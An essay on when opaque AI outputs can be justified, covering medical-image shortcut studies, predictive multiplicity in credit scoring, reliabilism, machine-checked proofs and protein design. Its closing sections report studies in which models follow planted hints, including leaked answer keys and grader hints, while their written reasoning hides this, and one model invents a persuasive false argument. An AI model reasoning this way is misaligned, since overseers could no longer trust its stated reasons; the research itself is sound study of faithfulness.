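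### Answering without the picture

Recent tests of general-purpose models remove or change the evidence a correct answer should depend on. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from multiple-choice questions published by two medical journals. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81 to 68 per cent on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and from 87 to 83 per cent on those from *JAMA*. High accuracy without the images is by itself weak evidence of shortcuts, because the questions also describe the patient, and a good doctor could often guess the answer from the description.

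The team then selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 still got 38 per cent right without the image, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. Its score fell to 20 per cent when the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. GPT-5 had apparently been using the familiar set of options to identify the answer.

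But GPT-5 did use the images. With them, it got 66 per cent of the 175 questions right. In another test, on 40 questions, Gu and colleagues swapped each image for one that made a different option correct, and GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83 to 52 per cent. If it had ignored the images, it would have kept giving the old answers and scored close to zero. Reliance on images varies between models. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) substituted wrong images in Italian clinical questions, and accuracy fell by 27.9 points for one model but by only 2.4 for another.

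*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks. Without any images, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their original accuracy on average. That figure is less damning than it sounds, because it includes lucky guesses and one of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions. The researchers also deleted every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro's score on a microscopy benchmark fell from 69 to 23 per cent after the deletions. But three models guessing at random among five options would eliminate about half of the questions, and the deletions probably removed the easier ones. GPT-5.1 scored 15 per cent on the remaining microscopy questions, which is below chance, so the filter may have favoured questions whose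 wording misleads models.

Their best experiment avoids these problems. They trained a small language model that couldn't process images on the text of questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. This result won't go out of date when better models appear, because it concerns the benchmark. A high score on it isn't by itself a reason to believe that a system has read the X-ray.

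Sometimes the images are fine but the test measures the wrong task. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) notes that language models get near-perfect scores on medical licensing exams, but argues that these exams reflect clinical practice poorly. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 sets of conditions. The tool recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52 per cent of the emergencies.

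### Equally accurate networks that disagree

Suppose the bank's test borrowers resemble its new applicants, and the bank has found no shortcuts in the network. It then retrains the network from different random starting weights, and the second network is exactly as accurate as the first. The applicant whose risk score was 0.8 now scores 0.4, which is below the bank's threshold, so she gets her loan.

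Two networks that are each right 90 per cent of the time can disagree about as many as 20 per cent of applicants if they make their mistakes on different people. Such disagreement between equally accurate models is called predictive multiplicity, and its extent varies in practice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) compared two models that rank college applicants and are similar in aggregate. The models put 73.2 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Many of these differences were small (the average was about one and a half tenths), but some applicants moved by three tenths or more. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) argues that even when many equally good models exist, their predictions may overlap so much that the problem is far milder than worst-case calculations suggest.

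Two networks can also give all the same answers for different reasons. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models with identical predictions across a dataset, one influenced by gender and the other relying on variables such as income and tax history. Testing the models on that dataset would not reveal this difference, though a bank would have very different reasons for trusting each one.

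The general problem is underspecification, which means that the training data and the test score together don't determine which of many networks the bank ends up with. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) retrained networks, changing only the random seed. The networks got nearly the same standard test scores but behaved differently in stress tests, for instance on eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data.

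The second network is just as accurate as the first, so the first network's accuracy gives the bank no reason to prefer 0.8 to 0.4. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) says of similar cases in medicine that a random seed ultimately determines what some patients are told. This doesn't necessarily make the applicant's refusal unjustified, because the bank has to draw the line somewhere, and two experienced loan officers might disagree about her too. It seems more useful to treat the networks' disagreement as evidence that her case is uncertain. The bank could train ten networks and report how they split. If seven would refuse her and three would lend, 21 of the 45 possible pairs disagree. The share of pairs that disagree is one of the measures in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026).

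The bank can sometimes do better by going back to its records. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) studies a procedure that Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and colleagues proposed. Suppose the first network's scores average 0.8 for a group of 500 past borrowers and the second's average 0.4. If 350 of them defaulted, the true rate was 0.7, so the second network was further off. The procedure raises the second network's scores for that group by 0.3, which also makes the network more accurate overall, then looks for another group on which the two disagree. It continues until any remaining disagreements affect few people.

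This answers the charge of arbitrariness well, at least where there are enough past borrowers to check. It doesn't address shortcuts, because ten networks trained on the old files would probably all rely on the broker and so agree with one another.

### What a causal claim adds

The network's score is a claim about association, namely that about 80 per cent of past applicants who resembled this one defaulted. A causal claim is about what would happen if somebody changed something. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened to this particular applicant if her past had been different.

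Suppose that half of all applicants have unstable finances. Of these, 80 per cent have earlier defaults on file and 70 per cent will fail to repay a new loan. Among the other half, the figures are 20 and 10 per cent. Suppose also that an earlier default has no effect of its own on later repayment. Then 58 per cent of the applicants with earlier defaults will fail to repay, compared with 22 per cent of those without. Earlier defaults are a very useful predictor here, but if an applicant cleared hers by borrowing from her brother, her finances would be just as unstable and she would be no more likely to repay. Once enough applicants learned to do this, the bank's own use of the score would have weakened the correlation.

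A counterfactual about the network doesn't establish one about the applicant. The bank can rerun the network to check that her score would have been 0.45 with one default instead of two, but this doesn't show that she would have been more likely to repay. Loan records alone can't show that either, because the same records could arise whether defaults cause later trouble or are only a symptom. An experiment could help separate these possibilities, but it would give only averages, and nobody can observe what the same woman would have done with a different past.

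Evidence can predict an outcome well without causing it. A shadow on an X-ray is evidence of pneumonia because pneumonia causes the shadow, and it does so in every hospital. The correlation between pneumonia and a hospital's markers, however, depends on who sends patients there. Causal knowledge helps us tell in advance which correlations will hold when conditions change.

A model may score well on a test without learning the law behind the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where planets would go next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an *R*² (the share of variation it accounted for) above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law says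 that this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and several of the formulas didn't involve distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a simple model that was given the planets' true masses, positions and velocities.

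Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the format of the original model's data. The model had to learn 7,000 separate codes for positions along each axis, with no indication that neighbouring codes meant neighbouring places. They trained new transformers on plain coordinates with some noise added. When a transformer received only the last two positions, they could read the force from its activations almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.999). When it received the last 100, they could instead read the shape of the whole ellipse, and the force less accurately (about 0.9).

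A transformer that sees only two positions has to compute something like the force to predict accurately, because over a short time step the next position is roughly a straight-line continuation of the last two plus a correction proportional to the force. More importantly, the transformer that saw more positions predicted better, so choosing by accuracy would have favored the model that used ellipses. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for understanding the governing mechanism, and they speculate that only a model with the mechanism can be relied on in situations unlike its training data.

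Relying on correlation does not by itself make a judgement unjustified. If it did, we would have to give up most of medicine and a good deal of physics. Kepler could describe the planets' orbits as ellipses but lacked the law that explains them, and astronomers were right to trust his predictions. Vafa and colleagues compare neural networks to Kepler in this respect, and add that animal breeders used patterns of inheritance long before Mendel had a theory of them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. Even Newton's law of gravitation rested on observed regularities, and it was slightly wrong about Mercury's orbit.

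I think this reply refutes the claim that correlation can never justify an output. But the aspirin example is weaker than it sounds, because doctors could give people the drug and see what happened, which is evidence of a cause even when the mechanism is unknown. Breeders likewise chose which animals to mate. Both groups had tested their correlations by intervening, often under varied conditions, while the correlations a network learns from a bank's old files have not been tested this way.

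A radiologist may be unable to say why a shadow looks like pneumonia, and her skill may come entirely from the thousands of cases she has seen, but she will notice that something is wrong if the screen is blank. But when Asadi and colleagues asked leading models about images that had never been supplied, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60 per cent of the time on average.

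## Can an output be justified without knowing how it was produced?

Someone may accept an opaque network's output because the network is usually right about similar cases, and so is probably right about this one. Or she may have checked the output by some means that doesn't depend on the network. Either way, she doesn't need to follow the recorded computation or know which parts of the network were responsible for the output.

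### Computational reliabilism

The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. By this standard, most of us are justified in believing that a door is closed when we see that it is, even though we have little idea how our visual system works. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in 2018 and called the result computational reliabilism. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends it to machine learning.

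He opposes the view that nobody is justified in believing an output until someone has shown how the algorithm arrived at it. Durán thinks this is circular, because the functions that produced an output can't also vouch for it. His own account goes like this:

1. A person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it.
2. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose at hand.
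3. Reliability is a propensity. It concerns how the algorithm would do over an appropriate range of cases, so a lucky streak is not enough.
4. An algorithm gets its credit for reliability from what Durán calls reliability indicators, which come in three kinds.

| Kind of indicator | What it covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical performance | Accuracy, error rates, handling of data, tests on unusual inputs, past successes and failures of the same methods | Doctors compare the predicted course of a disease with the records of earlier patients |
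| Scientific practice | The expertise of the people involved, and how far they have built accepted concepts and theories into the algorithm | BenevolentAI, a system that searches for drugs, uses known links between genes, diseases and drugs |
| Social construction of reliability | Debate, replication and experiments in the wider community | Other researchers challenge one of BenevolentAI's suggestions |

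Indicators can also count against an algorithm. The software of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients overdoses of radiation. Its makers had tested it poorly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism.

Durán's main example of why accuracy is not enough is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs and reported an AUC of 0.954. (Durán takes this to mean that the network was right about 95 per cent of the time, but AUC measures how well a network ranks cases, and its accuracy can be quite different.) When they retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán still thinks they had no justification for believing that anybody was a criminal. He calls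 such work "just a bunch of data analysis" because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and their network had no connection with any research on these.

He is surely right about the network, but it is less clear that this follows from his definition. If the network really would classify strangers correctly 95 per cent of the time, it would be reliable in his sense, whatever criminologists thought of it. The lack of support from criminology is a reason to suspect that its test score was misleading and that it would not be so accurate on strangers. It seems best to treat the indicators as evidence of reliability, which can be strong or weak and can turn out to be wrong.

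BenevolentAI does better on all three kinds. A team led by Peter Richardson used it to search for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19, and it identified baricitinib, a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. Other researchers warned that baricitinib could weaken the body's own antiviral response and harm patients with poor immunity, and Richardson's team accepted this limit. Durán imagines a version of BenevolentAI with no biology built in, and says that researchers would be justified in believing its suggestion only after relating it to what they know about the disease and running clinical trials. But by then the trials would justify their belief in the drug, and it would hardly matter whether the algorithm was reliable.

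Durán admits that he has no rule for weighing the indicators or resolving conflicts between them. This is a serious gap. If a bank's network has excellent test scores but no basis in economics, one assessor might pass it and another fail it, and his theory would give neither a reason to change her mind.

### Medicine without mechanisms

Doctors have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, but it is still uncertain why it works. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that cases like this are normal in medicine, and that we shouldn't hold networks to a standard doctors don't meet. A clinician who adjusts a treatment for an elderly patient with three other illnesses also draws on associations she may be unable to state.

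London adds that acting on explanations has sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from coming back, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped the trial early because these people were developing cancer and dying more often than the control group. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is this patchy, careful testing matters more than explanation, and that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models could lead to deaths.

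In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) calls this position the Validation View. On this view, a clinician is justified in using a black box's output if the black box has passed the kind of tests we require of drugs and devices.

The comparison with lithium is a good answer to anyone who demands an explanation in every case, but it requires more evidence than a test score. A randomised drug trial compares patients who received the drug with patients who didn't. An equivalent trial for a network would show its predictions to some doctors but not others, then compare their patients' health. A network that beats doctors on stored scans could fail such a trial if doctors ignore it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. Developers can also retrain a network after the trial, whereas lithium stays the same, so the trial's results may not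 apply to the new version.

### Reliable about which cases?

A reliability figure refers to a class of cases, and every output belongs to many classes. The refused applicant belongs to the classes of all applicants, people with low incomes and people with two recent defaults, and the network's accuracy may differ greatly between them. Epistemologists call the difficulty of choosing between such classes the generality problem.

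The choice can reverse the verdict. Suppose Wu and Zhang's network correctly classified 95 per cent of criminals and 95 per cent of everybody else. About two-fifths of their photographs showed criminals, but suppose the network is now used on 10,000 passers-by, of whom only 100 are criminals. It flags 95 criminals and 495 innocent people. It is right about 95 per cent of the passers-by, which easily satisfies Durán's definition, but only about 16 per cent of the people it flags are criminals.

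A reliabilist can reply that we should ask how reliable the flags are, not the outputs in general. That is reasonable, but we could then ask about flags for young men, or flags in poor light, and each narrower class has fewer past cases to learn from. If a network has been right about all *n* cases in a class, we can't rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any error rate *e* for which (1 − *e*)ⁿ is at least 0.05. For large *n*, this means any rate up to about 3/*n*. A perfect record on 3,000 ordinary scans limits the error rate to about 0.1 per cent, while a perfect record on 30 scans of a rare tumour is compatible with an error rate of nearly 10 per cent.

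Even these limits assume that new cases resemble the old ones. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of dragonflies, which find water by the way it polarises light. Oil polarises light far more strongly, so dragonflies land in pools of oil and get stuck.

A model's measured reliability also depends on how we count successes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) gave 18 AI models 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The stricter count raised the failure rate from about 3 per cent to 14 per cent for the same models.

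If each model had always failed on the same questions, the stricter count would have made no difference. If every answer had an independent 3 per cent chance of being wrong, five tries would have been enough to bring the score down to 86 per cent, because 0.97⁵ is about 0.86. Many of the errors must therefore fall on questions that a model gets right on some occasions and wrong on others, which makes it hard to mark out a class of questions on which the model is safe. Someone who asks one question once can reasonably go by the higher figure. A hospital that puts the same kind of question to a model every day, and needs a correct answer each time, should go by the lower one. (Both figures may understate reliability on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong.)

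### From believing an output to acting on it

In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a network that predicted which pneumonia patients were in most danger. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which matched the records, but these patients did well because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor could justifiably believe that a patient with asthma who received the usual treatment was unlikely to die. But if she sent him home because of the low score, he would lose the treatment that kept his risk low.

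Durán uses this case to argue that accuracy and expertise are not enough for reliability, because doctors assume that such a system compares patients who get the same care. A simpler explanation is that the network reliably predicted how patients would fare with the care they usually got, but the doctors needed to know how patients would fare if they all got the same care. Finding this out took knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma, which accuracy figures don't provide.

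Holm worries about moving from prediction to treatment for a different reason. In his example, an opaque system ranks removing both breasts as the best option for a woman with breast cancer. Her doctor knows that the system is accurate but can't tell her why this option is more likely to go well than the others. Holm thinks a good record may be enough for some medical decisions, but that doctors owe patients more when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. He adds that no prediction, however accurate, settles what to do, because the patient may refuse a treatment that would end an activity she loves.

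His last point is correct, but it applies equally to outputs that come with an explanation, since an account of the network's workings wouldn't contain the patient's values either. Doctors could also give her much of what she needs from sources outside the network, including the survival rates and side effects for each option and whether the ranking counts years of life or something else. If they can, it is less obvious that she also needs to know how the network produced the ranking.

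Smart and colleagues accept reliabilism as an account of justified belief. An expert birdwatcher is justified in identifying a flycatcher even if she can't say how she does it, and they think the same goes for a well-trained network. But they deny that reliability alone can justify decisions that change people's lives, such as keeping someone in prison or refusing a loan. They think the person affected must also be able to contest the decision, and somebody must be accountable for it. A prisoner with a high risk score can't present extenuating circumstances to the model. They therefore want such models to be surrounded by human procedures, which they call a moral "wrapper".

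The requirement is sound, but opacity is not the main obstacle to meeting it. An applicant can't explain extenuating circumstances to a readable points table any more than to a network. A bank could meet much of the requirement by giving applicants their files, appointing an official with the power to overturn refusals, and taking responsibility for mistakes. Opacity does limit what an appeal can achieve. An applicant whose file contains another customer's defaults can point to the error, but if her file is correct and the fault is in how the network processed it, she has nothing specific to object to.

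### Who can vouch for an opaque tool?

In Goldman's original theory, a reliable process justifies a belief even if nobody knows the process is reliable. This doesn't much help someone deciding whether to rely on a network. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue that the person who uses an output needs a justification available to her, consisting of reasons to think the process is reliable.

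Schmidt and Blatt give the example of a robot that helps the emergency services explore dangerous buildings. Its screen might label an object "door, 100%". A developer who knows the system's weaknesses treats the label with caution, while a new user may think it is beyond doubt. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that reliability belongs to the person and the machine together, so the same system can be reliable for the developer and unreliable for the new user. The robot also draws a map of radiation, but the map currently shows only radiation from solid objects. A police officer who doesn't know this could read an accurate map, wrongly conclude that a contaminated laboratory is safe, and walk in.

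They also think that the required rate of true beliefs should rise with the moral stakes. Few users could assess any of this themselves, so they would rely on independent certifiers. The certifiers would need a "construction model", which lists the main components and design choices, the problems the developers expect and the precautions they have taken. This is much less than a full account of how the network reaches its outputs. But reliabilism still can't entirely avoid questions about the inside of a system, because someone who knows nothing about its construction won't know where to look for its errors.

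Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, doubts that anybody can vouch for an opaque network in the way that science requires. She argues that scientists can constantly use results they lack the skill to check because they trust the colleagues who produced them. This trust is more than reliance, since a colleague who fakes data betrays us, whereas a rope that breaks only disappoints us. When a biologist uses a microscope she doesn't understand, she trusts its designers, who do. There is no such person for an opaque network, which may have choices built into it that nobody made knowingly and for which nobody can take informed responsibility.

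Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies to Koskinen that taking responsibility for a tool doesn't require fully understanding it. It is enough to design, monitor and control the tool so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. Parents are usually liable for the damage their three-year-old does, although they can't follow what goes on in the child's brain. Researchers can't fully see into their own minds either, so by Koskinen's standard nobody could take responsibility for a researcher's conclusions, including the researcher. Peters also warns that Koskinen's standard would give developers an excuse to avoid responsibility.

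Koskinen answered that developers can be morally and legally responsible for building a tool without being able to take *informed epistemic* responsibility for its results. That responsibility requires someone who can explain, on request, the criteria behind each classification. Peters, in *Living with Uncertainty*, responds that human classifiers can't guarantee such an explanation either, and that responsibility and trust come in degrees. A radiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to plaques on the scan, her training and her record, but she can't prove that nothing else influenced her.

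Koskinen's argument about the child is more convincing than Peters's. A neighbour can bill the boy's parents because they are liable for him, but their liability is no reason to believe what he says. Peters has a stronger argument about researchers, because other people's minds are opaque too and science still works. But science works partly for a reason that Koskinen gives, which is that scientists have to justify their claims in public, and the justification need not resemble the thinking that led to the claim. Others can examine the data and the argument without knowing anything about the scientist's mind. A network's opacity matters much less if its output can be justified publicly in the same way.

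### Discovery and justification

Duede builds on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they find out whether the ideas are true. Mathematicians used a neural network in the context of discovery, to find a possible link between two kinds of properties of knots, and then justified the link by proving it.

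The pattern does not require a proof. In Duede's other example, the best theory of where aftershocks occur had an AUC of 0.583, while a network trained on past earthquakes reached 0.85. Researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found that three of them, which geophysicists had not thought relevant, accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Scientists could then use those quantities to build a better theory. They can judge that theory by how well it fits known physics and predicts aftershocks, without having to establish that the network represents any of the three quantities.

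A network used for discovery only has to produce ideas worth testing, and its outputs need not be reliable enough to believe. Whether an output is used for discovery or needs justification depends on what people do with it. A biologist who uses a predicted protein shape to choose her next experiment is using it for discovery, but if she publishes the prediction as the protein's actual shape, it needs a justification of its own. Duede wrote in 2022 that, apart from the network's internal logic and its past accuracy, nobody had yet given compelling grounds for thinking such outputs reliable. Durán's indicators are an attempt to supply such grounds.

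### A proof of 17 million lines

Mathematics has the most powerful independent checks. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. If one step fails, the kernel rejects the whole proof. It does this without any information about who or what wrote the proof.

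In November 2026 this method settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found a proof with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge guided the approach, but according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

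Reading the proof at one line per second, without sleep, would take a person more than six months. Nobody had read all of it when the community certified it, and nobody knew which computations inside Claude had produced it. Neither fact is a reason to doubt the theorem. The proof derives the hypothesis from the axioms of mathematics. It doesn't record the network's computation or the mechanism behind it, and it would be just as strong if Claude had reached every line by luck.

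A little arithmetic shows why the network's reliability drops out. Let *r* be the proportion of a network's attempted proofs that are correct. Suppose the checker accepts every correct proof and wrongly accepts a faulty one with probability *f*. Then the probability that an accepted proof is correct is

*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

If only one in a thousand of a network's proofs is correct and the checker passes one faulty proof in a million, a proof that passes has a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct. We can therefore be justified in believing the proofs that pass, even though the network is nearly always wrong.

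We still have to rely on the checker, but its kernel is a short program that experts can read, and they can run the same proof through a second checker written by other people. They also have to make sure that the proof adds no unproved assumptions and that the statement in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis, because the checker would also accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement. These are small tasks compared with reading the proof. Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), reported computer checks that confirmed the original proof and a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November.

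Two months before the proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had objected to this way of making progress in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). The signatories, including Terence Tao, accept that AI can solve major problems. But they criticise companies for using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them was only ever a proxy for the real goal, understanding. A mathematician who spends years on a problem usually develops ideas that help with other problems, and a proof that nobody can follow may contribute few such ideas.

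This objection doesn't weaken the justification. Many theorems have the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then...", and their conclusions now hold whether or not anybody understands the proof. The medallists lack an explanation, which a checker doesn't provide. People can still look for one afterwards by shortening the proof and picking out its main ideas, and knowing that the proof has no errors helps them do so.

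### Proteins in the laboratory

Outside mathematics, the check usually comes from an experiment. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general-purpose models can use reasoning and code to design new proteins. The proteins were meant to bind to chosen targets, and specialised biology models helped supply sequences and select candidates. In laboratory tests, designs based on GPT-6.2's work showed evidence of binding across five targets. UA.News reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026) that about 11 per cent of the designs bound.

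Nearly nine out of ten of these designs failed, so they would be poor if taken as predictions. But a laboratory can make and test many designs and keep the ones that work. As with a proof, it doesn't matter how the model arrived at them.

The experiment is a weaker check than the kernel, however. Suppose that 11 out of 100 designs really bind, and that a test detects all 11 but also passes 5 per cent of the others. Then about 15 designs pass, and more than a quarter of those don't bind. Laboratories can reduce this share by testing again with a different method. Binding to a target in a laboratory also doesn't show that a protein binds only to that target, survives in the body or cures a disease, and each of those claims would need its own experiment.

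### Why nobody can check a refusal in the same way

The applicant's score of 0.8 is a prediction, so the bank has nothing to test it against when it has to decide. If the bank gives her the loan, a default would favour 0.8 over the retrained network's 0.4 by only two to one, and repayment would favour 0.4 by three to one. One outcome can't show that either probability was right, and the bank needs many similar borrowers to tell the two networks apart. It therefore has to return to reliability and the question of which borrowers count as similar.

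If the bank refuses her, it doesn't get even this one outcome. It can see which loans went bad, but not which refusals were mistakes. It could find out by lending to a random sample of people it would normally refuse. But if the scores are correct, 1,000 loans to people who score 0.8 would lead to about 800 defaults, which would cost the bank a great deal and leave many of those borrowers worse off.

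A prognosis is also hard to check because it can affect the outcome it predicts. If a network predicts that a patient will die and his doctors stop treating him, his death seems to confirm the prediction. If they treat him more aggressively and he lives, the prediction seems to have been wrong, though it may have been correct for the care he would otherwise have received. In either case, the doctors can't observe what would have happened if they had treated him differently.

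Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one, which is why the kernel is so useful. This is not true of forecasts. A loan officer who reviews the refusal can confirm that the file belongs to the applicant and that the defaults are real. But to judge whether the applicant would have repaid, the officer has to make her own forecast from the same facts, and she may well make the same mistake.

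## Can a model's written reasoning serve as its justification?

A loan officer who reviews a refusal has more to examine if the system wrote out its reasons. Suppose the bank gives the applicant's file to a language model instead of a credit network. The model recommends a refusal and writes that her income barely covers her rent, that she has defaulted twice in eighteen months and that a stable job doesn't outweigh this. Many researchers treat such a chain of thought as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 out of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also presented it as a way to make models interpretable. Among medical papers, 16 out of 42 did.

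A language model writes its reasoning one token at a time. It passes all the text so far through its layers to score every possible next token, a program adds one of the likely ones to the text, and the process repeats. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how much the model can work out for any single token, and writing out intermediate steps helps it get around that limit. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, a model can write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and then it only has to add two numbers already in the text. The text is part of the computation here, so changing the 340 to 350 would probably change the answer from 408 to 418.

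The text need not play this role. If the layers have already computed 408 when the model starts writing, the two lines at most describe that computation, and the description could be wrong. The lines could also be neither part of the computation nor a description of it, because a model can imitate the worked solutions in its training data, which usually contain such lines.

Training doesn't determine which of these happens. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Theater* that this encourages relevant and mostly true text, because such text helps the model reach the answer. They also argue that it doesn't discourage long-winded text or push the model to indicate early which answer it is likely to give.

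### A good argument and the actual cause

We can ask whether a model's written reasoning is a sound argument for its answer and whether that reasoning produced the answer. Researchers call the second property faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output.

An argument can justify an answer without being faithful to how the model reached it. The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case, but an argument in ordinary English can also justify an answer if a reader can check all of it. Anyone can confirm that 340 + 68 = 408, so it wouldn't matter if the model had remembered the answer instead of calculating it. A faithful account, like the doctor's "because of his eyebrows", can also be a terrible argument.

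The case for refusing the loan is harder to check. The officer can confirm that the rent and the defaults are in the file, but these facts don't prove that the applicant will fail to repay, and a different selection of true facts might make an equally good case for lending. How strongly the argument supports the recommendation depends on how often the model would write an equally persuasive one for a wrong recommendation. Suppose the model's recommendations are right 80 per cent of the time, and it writes a persuasive argument for 95 per cent of the right ones. If it also does so for 90 per cent of the wrong ones, a persuasive argument raises the chance that the recommendation is right from 80 to only 81 per cent. If it does so for only 30 per cent of the wrong ones, the chance rises to 93 per cent.

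Models can write plausible arguments for wrong answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) describes a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, in which a planted hint pointed the model DeepSeek-R1 to a wrong option. In its reasoning, the model wrote that high blood sugar helps bacteria grow, which supports another option. In its answer, it argued for the hinted option by claiming that diabetics produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to build up on the catheter. That argument does not appear in its reasoning, and a reader who isn't a urologist would probably find it convincing.

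Faithfulness therefore matters most when readers can't fully check the argument, or when they want to know how the model will treat future applicants.

### Planting a hint

In the best-known test of faithfulness, researchers give a model a question containing a feature that shouldn't decide the answer, then check whether its written reasoning mentions that feature. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature, which affected the models' answers but went unmentioned in their chains of thought. Such a test can show that the reasoning omitted something that influenced the answer, but not that the rest of the reasoning had no influence. A model that does mention the feature may still give a poor account of everything else that affected its answer.

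Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. When further training made models exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

*Lie to Me* extends the test to 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, ranging in size from 7 billion to 685 billion weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions: 300 from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then answered them again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. One hint attributed the option to a Stanford professor, and another presented it as the model's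 own earlier answer. A third placed it in an answer key in the question's metadata, a fourth revealed that an automatic grader would accept it, and a fifth presented it as obtained through unauthorised access to the answers. The sixth moved it to position A.

In 41,832 runs, the five hints written in words led models to switch to the hinted option 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then read the reasoning in each of these cases and judged whether it acknowledged relying on the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7 per cent of cases overall, but the rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was hardly related to model size. Models acknowledged the unauthorised-access hint 79.4 per cent of the time and the grader hint 77.7 per cent, but the professor hint only 53.9 per cent and the hint about their own supposed earlier answer 35.5 per cent. This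 is a problem for anyone who relies on written reasoning in practice, because a loan file is much more likely to contain a colleague's opinion than an answer obtained without authorisation.

Even when the reasoning mentions a hint, the user may never see that mention, because many products show only the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint and searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to it. The words appeared in both in 32.4 per cent of cases, only in the reasoning in 55.4 per cent, only in the answer in 0.5 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent.

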